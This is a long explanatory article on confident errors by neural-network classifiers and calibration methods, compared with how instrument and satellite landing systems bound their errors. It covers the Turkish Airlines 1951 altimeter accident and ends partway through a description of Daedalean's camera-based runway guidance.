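# Confident errors by classifiers in aircraft landing and other safety-critical decisions

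## What a classifier's confidence means and what an error costs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of several categories. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and they attach a number, called the confidence, to each answer. People usually read the confidence as the probability that the answer is right, so they take "runway, 0.98" to mean a 98% chance that the picture shows a runway.

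Other parts of a system use the classifier's confidence to decide what to do. A landing system can continue an approach when confidence is high and break it off when it is low. A car can brake or wait for the next frame, and a hospital can decide whether to send a scan to a second doctor. These checks catch errors made with low confidence, but they miss confident errors, which are wrong answers whose confidence is high enough for the system to act on them without further checks.

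### From an image to a score

A neural network receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. The last layer produces one number per category, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

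pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k and pₖ is the resulting score. For example, a toy network with three categories, runway, road and field, might produce logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "runway", with a confidence of 0.844.

The division forces the scores to sum to one whatever the picture shows. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a zip-code reader applied to a page with a bug splattered across it. The classifier has to divide the whole probability among the ten digits, because it has no other category. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so if every logit in the toy example drops by 10, to −6, −8 and −9, the scores do not change. An image that resembles nothing in the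 training set, but resembles a runway slightly more than a road, can still get a runway score of 0.844.

Rudner and Toner explain that adding a "none of the above" category mostly fails to fix the problem, because developers would need training examples of everything that might belong in it, and nobody has those.

Training can also make a network overconfident. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct category, so raising that score from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. With unlimited data, the loss would be lowest at the true probabilities. With a finite training set, a large network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident in its correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) traced this effect in training curves in *On Calibration of Modern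 Neural Networks*. The inflated confidence carries over to new images, where some of the answers are wrong. On one benchmark, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse, so a developer who selects for accuracy will keep the badly calibrated network.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Write Y for the true category, Ŷ for the network's answer and S for its confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if

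P(Ŷ = Y | S = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1.

In words: of all the answers given at 0.9, 90% are right, and the same holds at every other level.

A reliability curve shows how well calibrated a model is by plotting its stated confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of its answers that are right on the vertical axis. The curve follows the diagonal from bottom left to top right if the model is calibrated, falls below it if the model is overconfident, and rises above it if the model is underconfident. For example, an overconfident model might be right on only 75% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence.

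The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the curve down to one figure. Since no test set has enough answers at exactly 0.9, the analyst sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers. For an invented test of 1,000 images and three bands:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
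|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.97 | 600 | 564 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.053. The top band has the smallest gap, but the model makes 36 errors there, when its confidence implies 18. A system that acts only on those answers therefore encounters twice as many errors as its designers allowed for.

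Real studies tend to use 15 bands. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that the banding scheme can change the result and makes it sensitive to small test sets. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores its input and always outputs the base rate of each category. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone. They and many others also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the scores and the truth. A model that always outputs base rates cannot get a perfect Brier score when the categories vary.

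### Kinds of doubt, and tools for handling it

Aleatory uncertainty comes from the data. If fog hides the runway markings, for example, further training will not recover them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. A single softmax score does not separate the two, and it may not reflect epistemic uncertainty at all, since a network can produce a high score for an input on which it had no relevant training.

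Epistemic uncertainty grows under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. Engineers who expect snow can prepare for it, so the difficulty is with shifts that nobody anticipated.

Several tools can adjust a classifier's confidence, but all of them have limitations. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant, T, before the softmax. The developer chooses T using a held-out set of labelled images. With T = 2, the confidence in the toy example falls from 0.844 to 0.629, but the answer stays "runway" because dividing by a constant does not change which logit is largest. However, a T chosen on clear-weather images does not account for fog.

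An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. These outputs tend to be similar for familiar images and to vary for unfamiliar ones, so their spread gives some measure of epistemic uncertainty, though running the ensemble takes several times as much computation as running one network. The networks can still all make the same mistake on an image, and the small spread then makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

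Conformal prediction outputs a set of categories instead of one. The developer uses calibration data to find the score that the correct category reaches in, say, 95% of cases. The classifier then outputs every category that reaches that score, which might be {runway} for one image and {runway, road} for another. Unlike the other methods, this one provides a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the correct category 95% of the time on average, but only if new data resemble the calibration data. Rudner and Toner point out that this assumption fails in exactly the applications where people want better uncertainty estimates, and that often nobody can detect the failure.

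Out-of-distribution detection flags images unlike those the model was built on. But an unfamiliar image does not always lead to an error, and an object detector can overlook a person in an ordinary picture. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, observe that object detectors can miss pedestrians or workers without any warning, and that the usual out-of-distribution detection methods do not directly predict such failures.

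Abstention means withholding the classifier's answer and passing the decision to a fallback. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to count the errors this avoids and the correct answers it loses. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and a rejection rule withholds 60 answers, half of which would have been wrong. The errors that get through fall from 50 to 20, but 30 correct answers are lost. A rule that withheld every answer would let no errors through, but the classifier would be useless. Abstention also needs a workable fallback. A train can stop on the track, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be something like a go-around, in which it breaks off the approach and climbs away to try again. Finally, abstention depends on a signal that is low when the answer is wrong, and for most systems that signal is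 again the confidence score.

### What tests have found

Overconfidence in neural networks is a fairly recent discovery. In 2005, researchers reported that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-category tasks. Guo and colleagues later compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. The older design had an ECE of 4.85%, while the deep network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the other models they tested, on images and text, fell between 4% and 10%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown a cause. Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant T, reduced the deep network's ECE to 1.26%. They chose T using images from the same source as the test images, so the result covers only familiar data.

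Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on distorted images, using a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs. They applied 16 types of distortion to the test images, each at five strengths. The median expected calibration error (ECE) across all 80 distortions was 0.102 for the plain network, 0.072 after temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble of networks. For a quarter of the distortions, the temperature-scaled network had an ECE of 0.129 or more. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then fed them images of an entirely different kind, and most methods still gave high-confidence answers.

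Those networks are old now, and overconfidence on familiar photographs has partly given way to underconfidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer designs and found them underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was lower than its accuracy. Mild distortion improved the calibration of such models by lowering their accuracy towards their confidence. Recalibrating the model EVA with temperature scaling on clean images raised its ECE under the strongest distortions by 0.034 compared with leaving it alone, presumably because the scaling had removed the underconfidence that offset the drop in accuracy.

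That finding does not seem to carry over to specialised images, such as those a landing system would use. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the same designs to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error as the images got worse. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures. Roschewitz and colleagues found more hopeful results with 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or region. Classifiers that started from large pretrained "foundation" models were clearly better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of them did best. But on several datasets, the methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on familiar data.

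Newer methods keep reducing calibration error on unfamiliar data. *TrustMix* (2026) reports the lowest or tied-lowest ECE under the heaviest image corruption on three benchmarks, after fitting on familiar data only. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) starts with models that were trained on photographs and have an ECE above 55% on sketches, and often reduces it to below 15%. That is a large improvement, but the resulting probabilities are still far from reliable enough to base a landing on.

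The study closest to aviation is probably *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 pretrained image encoders on aerial and satellite pictures. On clean images, the encoders averaged 84% accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. When synthetic cloud was added, accuracy fell to 34% at medium severity and 15% at the highest, but the models stayed overconfident, with ECEs between 0.32 and 0.82 at the highest severity. Nobody should expect good answers through full cloud cover, but a safe system needs the classifier to report low confidence there, and these models did not.

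The standard remedies did little:

- Temperature scaling left the ECE of the encoders built for satellite images where it was at medium cloud, 0.403 against 0.400.
- Ensembles helped somewhat, at extra cost, and for one encoder they did harm at the highest severity.
- A probabilistic output layer roughly halved the error under severe cloud, but it tripled the error on clean images.
- Withholding the least confident 10% of answers brought almost no gain in accuracy once the corruption was severe, because the wrong answers were not the least confident ones.

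Lehmann and colleagues trained only a small layer on top of fixed encoders, so full retraining might do better. The clouds were also artificial. Still, like the skin-lesion finding, the result indicates that good calibration on web photographs is weak evidence of good calibration on specialised imagery in bad conditions. A runway seen through haze is probably closer to that imagery than to a web photograph.

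Object detectors locate things in an image as well as naming them, and recalibrating their confidence does not make their detections more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews experiments in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more reliable in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Developers had also tuned the confidence thresholds on familiar data, and thresholds set that way do not guarantee any particular miss rate once the weather changes.

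Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can state their confidence when asked. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a small study with about 100 food photographs per condition. Severe darkening reduced one model's accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance for four options, but its stated confidence stayed near 0.87. Temperature scaling increased the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words separated right from wrong answers well in milder conditions, but not under severe darkening.

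In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained specifically for calibration. They replaced the model's written description of the image with a different one and measured how much the distribution of its confidence changed. It hardly changed in 82–90% of comparisons, against about 40% for the same model before calibration training. A larger model trained with the same method had a fairly low ECE of 0.081. A model can achieve such a score by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, even if its confidence depends little on what is in the image.

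### What an error costs

Accuracy and ECE treat all errors equally, though some have much worse consequences than others. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University, gives two examples. If a camera-guided aircraft mistakes a highway for a runway, it heads for traffic. If it mistakes a fire truck on the landing strip for a car, the error matters little, because both are obstacles and the pilot only needs to know that something is there.

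The priority changes even within one approach, from avoiding false runways when the aircraft is far out to not missing an obstacle when it is close in, where false alarms matter less. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry on the road, where overestimating the distance to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it, and warns that better scores on standard benchmarks may not improve safety.

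Costs can go straight into the decision. Let p be the probability that the runway is blocked, g the cost of a go-around and c the cost of a collision. If the aircraft lands, the expected cost is p × c, counting a landing on a clear runway as free. If it goes around, the cost is g whether or not anything was there. Landing is the better choice only if

p × c < g, which means p < g/c.

Suppose a collision is a million times as bad as a go-around. The aircraft should then land only if the probability of a blocked runway is below one in a million.

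Now suppose the model outputs a probability of one in ten million on an approach where the true rate is one in a thousand. The output is well under the limit, so the aircraft lands, at an expected cost of 1/1,000 × 1,000,000g, or 1,000g. A correct figure would have led to a go-around, at a cost of g.

On a single approach, underconfidence can never waste more than g, while overconfidence can lose nearly all of c. For example, if the model's stated chance of error is one in a thousand and the true chance is one in ten million, the aircraft goes around unnecessarily and wastes about 0.9g. This difference is a reason to prefer the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues found, at least until unnecessary go-arounds become so common that crews switch the system off.

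The rule is a simplification. A go-around carries risks of its own, which belong in g, and a camera that missed an obstacle once may miss it again on the second approach. But it does put the test results into proportion. An ECE of 0.01 would be excellent in any of the studies above, and it is an average gap ten thousand times as wide as a limit of one in a million. (Radio and satellite landing aids face similarly small probabilities and handle them with a computed bound on position error, the protection level.)

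An ordinary network can produce a probability of "one in ten million". With two categories, clear and blocked, a logit lead of about 16 for one category gives the other that probability, and a lead of about 7 gives it one in a thousand. Dividing the logits by 2.3 changes the first probability to the second.

Forsberg and colleagues, drawing on an earlier benchmark, treat a wrong answer given with high certainty as the most critical outcome for safety. The landing rule shows part of the reason. A wrong "clear" with a stated one-in-a-thousand chance of a blocked runway fails the test, so the error leads only to a go-around. A more confident wrong "clear" passes the test and also prevents the fallback, which low confidence would have triggered. Guo and colleagues describe such a fallback for cars, in which the car relies more on its other sensors for braking when the camera network cannot confidently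 tell whether something is in the way.

Other sensors may not help when the score is high. Suppose the aircraft also has a radar, and it picks up an echo that is eight times as likely from a blocked runway as from a clear one. If the two sensors err independently, the system multiplies the camera's odds of a blocked runway by eight, which raises the probability from one in ten million to eight in ten million. That is still under the limit, so the aircraft lands despite the echo. Starting from the true rate, the same echo would have raised the probability to about eight in a thousand.

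People weigh evidence in much the same way. Rudner and Toner describe a doctor who uses a classifier for retinal disease. The doctor would probably decide differently about further tests if the classifier gave a 30% chance of disease than if it gave 0.1%, although it would not label either scan as diseased. If the 0.1% is wrong, a doctor who might have spotted the disease unaided has a reason not to look for it, and the patient goes home.

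## How instrument and satellite landing systems handle doubt

A classifier that helps land an aircraft would work alongside radio beacons and satellite receivers, which use no machine learning and which regulators have certified for decades. This equipment also produces errors occasionally, and the rules for it start from how an error would affect the aircraft.

### Severity classes

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures on large aeroplanes into classes by the harm they could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives each class a permitted average probability per flight hour:

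| Class | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | around 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | around 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | around 10⁻⁷ or less |
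| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | around 10⁻⁹ or less |

At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic failure would occur about once in 67 years across a fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

The FAA treats these probabilities as guidelines that provide some of the evidence, and it separately requires that no single failure have a catastrophic result. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer cannot satisfy this rule by calculating that the failure is very rare. If a regulator counts a misclassification as a failure, a lone classifier whose mistake could crash the aircraft would break the rule however accurate it was. The FAA also wants manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, as far as is practical.

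### Lost guidance and false guidance

An instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to a runway with two radio signals. The localizer marks the centre line and the glide path marks the angle of descent. Each signal carries two tones, one stronger on each side of the correct line, and the aircraft's receiver works out its position from the difference in their strength.

If the landing signal disappears, the equivalent of a classifier abstaining, the cockpit instruments flag the loss and the crew can go around. A signal that shifts to mark a line beside the runway is equivalent to a confident error, because the instruments look normal and the autopilot follows the wrong line.

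ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets the international standard for these systems in *Annex 10* (2018). *Annex 10* defines integrity as the trust users can place in the correctness of the guidance, and measures it by the probability of not radiating a false signal. Continuity is the probability of not losing the signal. For landings in low visibility (Categories II and III), the localizer's chance of radiating false guidance must be no more than 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ in any landing, or one in two billion. Its chance of losing the signal must be below 2 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Over a final approach of two and a half minutes, that comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40,000 times the limit for false guidance.

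The gap makes sense because the two failures have different consequences. ICAO works from a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per landing for all failings of the ground equipment, aircraft and pilot combined. If every lost signal caused a fatal accident, the permitted losses would be 200 times that ceiling. They are tolerable because nearly all of them should end in a go-around. A loss in the last seconds is more serious, and the most demanding level of the standard doubles the 15-second period to 30. A crew that follows a false signal in thick fog has no reason to go around, so the allowance for false guidance has to be a small fraction of the ceiling, here a 200th.

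In better weather the pilot can catch the error. On a Category I approach the crew must see the runway by a height of about 200 feet, and ICAO relies almost entirely on the pilot to keep the risk under the accident ceiling. The recommended limit on false guidance is looser for these approaches, at 10⁻⁷ per landing, which equals the whole accident ceiling. The limit is 200 times stricter when the crew cannot check the guidance by looking outside.

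No transmitter is that reliable by itself. The standard therefore requires an automatic monitor that measures the signal and shuts it off when it drifts. For a Category III localizer, the monitor must act if the centre line shifts by more than 6 metres at the runway threshold, and false guidance must not last longer than two seconds. For Category I, the limits are 10.5 metres and ten seconds. If the monitor fails, the guidance must shut off too. The monitor thus replaces false guidance with no guidance, and a dangerous signal can persist only if the transmitter and the monitor both fail.

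ICAO gives an example of how to calculate the chance of that. If technicians check both parts at the same interval, T, the formula comes to

P = T² / (D₁ × D₂),

where D₁ is the average time between transmitter failures that produce a false signal, and D₂ is the average time between monitor failures that leave it unable to notice one. Suppose both are 100,000 hours. With a check every two hours, P is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the limit. With one check a day it is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than 100 times too high.

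Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently. That is a fair assumption for a transmitter and a well-separated monitor, but a much worse one for two neural networks trained on the same images.

Engineers also demonstrate continuity and integrity differently. They can confirm continuity by running the equipment and counting the outages, which typically takes at least 3,200 hours for the level that Category III requires. Unsafe monitor failures are too rare to count in any acceptable trial period, so ICAO accepts that only a rigorous analysis of the design can predict integrity. That analysis relies on known components with known failure rates. A neural network's mistakes do not come from a part wearing out, so it is hard to see what the analysis would use instead.

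### How a satellite receiver checks itself

A satellite receiver has to do more of this work on board. It measures its distance to each satellite by timing the signals, and needs at least four satellites to solve for its position and its own clock error. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses any extra satellites as a check. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, from a joint EU-US working group, RAIM in aviation dates from the late 1980s but supports only sideways guidance. Advanced RAIM would extend it to vertical guidance, where an unflagged error is classed as hazardous rather than major.

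The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* introduces the idea with two measurements of one unknown position, each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the measurements are 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5. The residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the estimate, are −5 and +5. Healthy measurements should hardly ever have errors that large.

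To test for a fault, the receiver divides the difference between the measurements by √2. The result does not depend on the true position, and without a fault it has a standard deviation of 1. Here the result is about 7, so at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty. The designer picks a threshold above which the receiver raises an alert. A lower threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms, which reduce continuity.

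If both measurements were wrong by the same amount, they would agree and the test would pass. This is the main weakness of any redundancy check. The chapter mentions two occasions when a fault affected several satellites of the Russian system, GLONASS, at once. In the worst case, such a fault shifts the calculated position while leaving all the measurements consistent with one another. A receiver that also uses a second constellation can compare them with measurements from that constellation, and the designers of Advanced RAIM consider simultaneous faults across constellations unlikely enough to neglect.

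With real satellites, the receiver computes its position from all of them, then recomputes it leaving out each one in turn. If satellite 4 is faulty, it pulls the full solution away from the true position but doesn't affect the solution computed without it. A large separation between the two therefore indicates a fault. The receiver can then try to exclude the faulty satellite and continue. Joerger and Pervan point out in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that this improves continuity but increases integrity risk.

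A position can pass the test and still be wrong, because a fault may be too small for the test to detect. The receiver therefore also computes a protection level, a bound on the position error chosen so that the error has only a specified, very small probability of exceeding it without an alert. The Parliament of Grenada's *Civil Aviation (Radio Navigational Aids) Regulations* (2025), which put ICAO's standard into national law, define the alert limit as the error tolerance that must not be exceeded without an alert. If the receiver computes a protection level larger than the alert limit, the aircraft cannot use the approach.

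### A worked example: LPV-200

LPV-200 is a type of satellite approach that brings an aircraft down to 200 feet before the crew has to see the runway. The main requirements are:

- a vertical alert limit of 35 metres and a horizontal one of 40 metres
- an alert within six seconds if the error exceeds either limit
- a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach that this alert fails to come
- a probability of at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ of losing the service in any 15 seconds

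Blanch et al. (2012) counted 2,939 approaches in the wider LPV family in the United States, more than twice the number of ILS approaches. The LPV approaches relied on augmentation systems, in which ground stations check the satellites and send corrections, but the comparison between protection level and alert limit is the same.

Suppose ten satellites are in view, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of being faulty during the approach. The height computed from all ten has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the height computed from any nine has a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. The separation between the two heights then has a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²), or 2 metres.

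The threshold is calculated from the allowed false-alarm probability. *Advanced RAIM* allots half of the continuity allowance, or 4 × 10⁻⁶, to the receiver's algorithm. Each of the ten tests can fail in either direction, so each direction gets a twentieth of that, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. A normal variable exceeds 5.07 standard deviations with that probability, so the threshold is 5.07 × 2 metres, or 10.1 metres.

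The vertical protection level, VPL, is the solution of

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The first term covers the case with no fault, in which only ordinary noise (σ₀ = 1.5 metres) can cause the error. Each term in the sum covers a fault in one satellite and multiplies the probability of that fault, pₖ, by a bound on the chance that the error exceeds the VPL even though the test has passed. When the test passes, the full solution differs by at most the threshold, Tₖ, from the solution that leaves out the faulty satellite. The error can then exceed the VPL only if ordinary noise in that second solution (σₖ = 2.5 metres) causes an error of more than VPL − Tₖ.

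With these numbers, the first term is negligible. The ten fault probabilities add up to 10⁻⁴, so Q must be 0.002, which corresponds to 2.88 standard deviations. The protection level is 10.1 + 2.88 × 2.5, or about 17 metres. This is below 35 metres, so the aircraft can fly the approach.

Now suppose that the height depends heavily on one well-placed satellite, and that leaving it out raises the standard deviation to 6 metres. The same calculation gives a threshold of 29.5 metres for that satellite and a protection level of about 42 metres, so the approach is unavailable. This is true even if every satellite is working perfectly and the computed height is right to within a metre, because the receiver cannot rule out with enough certainty that a fault in that one satellite has caused a dangerous error too small for the test to detect.

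(The satellite figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out simultaneous faults, constant biases and the share of the risk that belongs to horizontal errors. An actual LPV-200 receiver would also have to pass further tests. The algorithm description *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* requires, for example, a vertical error below 4 metres 95% of the time.)

Unlike a softmax score, such as 0.98 for a runway, a protection level accounts for the chance that an input is faulty and the size of the fault that the test could miss. But it is only as reliable as its assumptions about faults and noise. For satellites, those assumptions come from years of recorded service and from operators' published commitments, because service history alone could not establish such low fault rates. Direct testing is not a practical alternative because it would take too many trials (Blanch, 2026).

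Those assumptions can also be too cautious, which raises the protection level and can prevent normal operation. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) found that the standard algorithm, using GPS and Europe's Galileo satellites, produced vertical protection levels above 60 metres. Large errors in the Galileo signals were more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the algorithm had to assume a very wide normal distribution. A method that modelled the errors more closely kept the level below 40 metres and allowed normal operation more than 92% of the time with the 35-metre limit. Researchers have since tried to compute similar bounds for cameras, where the error model is much harder to justify.

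### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes a crash in which the aircraft's automation received a wrong height that was not flagged as unreliable. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots, and injuring 120.

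The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet, and the Board never established why. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally took its height from the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left-hand system detected an error in its own reading. The left-hand system classed −8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle kept using the left altimeter.

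The autothrottle therefore responded as if the aircraft were at the runway. It went into "retard flare", a mode that cuts thrust just before touchdown and normally starts below 27 feet. The other conditions for the mode, such as the position of the flaps, were met because the aircraft was preparing to land. According to the flight path published by AeroSafety World (2010), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, the throttles went to idle at about the time the aircraft left 2,000 feet.

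The autopilot, meanwhile, used the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed dropped. The two altimeter readings differed by about 2,000 feet, but the autothrottle still acted on one of them. Even the two-measurement test described above would have detected the disagreement immediately. With only two altimeters, it could not have identified the faulty one, but it did not need to do so to keep the engines from going to idle.

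Little in the cockpit gave the crew reason to doubt the automation. In a human factors study written for the Board in 2009, Sidney Dekker noted that no failure flag, warning or light indicated the altimeter fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the safety pilot, who was there to observe a training flight, mentioned the altimeter problem. But the manuals for use in flight contained no procedure for it, and the pilots' training had not covered its effect on the autothrottle. The displays also showed "RETARD", at a moment when low thrust looked normal. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up to meet the glide path from above, so it had to slow down and descend.

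The later warnings were about speed:

- At 750 feet the speed fell below the selected 144 knots.
- At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and flashed.
- At 460 feet the stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, went off.

The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled them back to idle. Full thrust came nine seconds after the stick shaker started. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet up, too low to recover.

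The Board attributed the stall partly to the crew, who had failed to monitor the speed and to carry out the recovery procedure correctly. The airline's rules also required them to go around at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing for the landing. Going around would probably have exposed the thrust problem while the aircraft still had enough height to recover, but the rule was triggered by the unfinished checklist and had no connection to the altimeter. The crew's share of the blame is disputed. According to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the Board took a decade to publish Dekker's study, which sharply criticised Boeing, and did so a day after the newspaper had detailed its findings. The accident report had left out or played down the most important of those findings.

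Boeing had known about the failure for years. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which negative altimeter readings had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded from statistics and simulator tests that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. In the same year, Boeing added a note to a guide used before departure, saying that if a radio altimeter was out of order, crews must not use the autopilot or autothrottle associated with it for the approach and landing. There was no equivalent instruction for an altimeter that failed in the air.

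A failure rate estimated from reports would also have been much too low. Boeing received about 13,000 reports a year on this generation of 737, very few of them about altimeter faults that affected the automatic flight system. Recorded flight data from several airlines showed that wrong readings were several times as common as the reports suggested. Two similar incidents had occurred shortly before the accident flight, but the crews did not report them because the fault had not recurred on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

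On 4 March 2009, a week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board sent Boeing a warning, and Boeing sent a notice about the accident to every airline that flew the 737. The Board asked whether the rule for faulty altimeters should also apply in flight. Boeing replied that an emergency checklist has to start from a failure that an alert or fault warning identifies, and this failure had produced neither. In its final report, the Board called on Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and on the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, to ensure that the autothrottle's response to wrong heights was evaluated and improved. It also asked all three to assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective.

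## Daedalean's camera-based runway guidance

A satellite receiver can compute a protection level because engineers know roughly how often satellites fail and how noisy their signals are. No comparable data exist for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, worked with EASA and the FAA to see whether errors measured on test images could be used instead.

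EASA published the report on the first joint project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which ended in May 2021 and covered in more depth runtime monitoring and how a network's errors pass through the software that uses its output. The two projects' main product was a development process drawn as a W. Developers first define the conditions of use, then gather images that represent those conditions and keep some of them out of the design work. If they follow the process, the error they measure on those unused images should hold in service.

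The FAA project tried this on a real landing aid between September 2020 and September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) reports the results. Daedalean wrote the document under an FAA contract, so the company was assessing its own system.

### From image to glide path

The landing aid serves light aircraft that land by day, in good visibility, on marked hard-surface runways. Its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions under which it should work, covers the approach from 2 nautical miles out to 0.3. Visibility must be at least 4 km and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. The camera takes six pictures a second, and the software processes them in five steps:

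1. A detector network searches the 12-megapixel picture for runways and gives each one a box and a confidence.
2. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame and offers a runway for selection only after several consecutive detections.
3. An extractor network takes a crop of 128 × 128 pixels around the selected runway and outputs six numbers. They are the two coordinates of the vanishing point, three angles that describe how the runway lies in the picture, and a distance in pixels to the runway threshold.
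4. Conventional code converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. A single camera cannot tell a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther off, so the code looks up the runway's width in a database.
5. A Kalman filter combines each new position with a prediction based on the aircraft's motion, and outputs the deviation from the glide path.

The software attaches an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag to its outputs so that a display or autopilot can disregard unreliable ones.

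Balduzzi and colleagues classified the possible failures much as ICAO does for radio beacons. Losing the guidance with a warning is a minor failure. Wrong guidance without a warning is major if a pilot is using the display as an aid and can see the runway. On an aircraft that lands itself, it is catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. They say that such an aircraft needs an independent monitor.

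### How good the stated uncertainty was

The extractor outputs measurements, so its calibration differs from a classifier's. For each of the six numbers, the network also outputs an estimated standard deviation of the error. If the errors are normally distributed and the estimates are accurate, about 68% of the errors fall within one estimated standard deviation. A lower share means the network is overconfident.

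Training teaches the network to estimate this figure from the picture. For a single number with error e and stated standard deviation s, the loss is, up to a constant,

log s + e²/(2s²).

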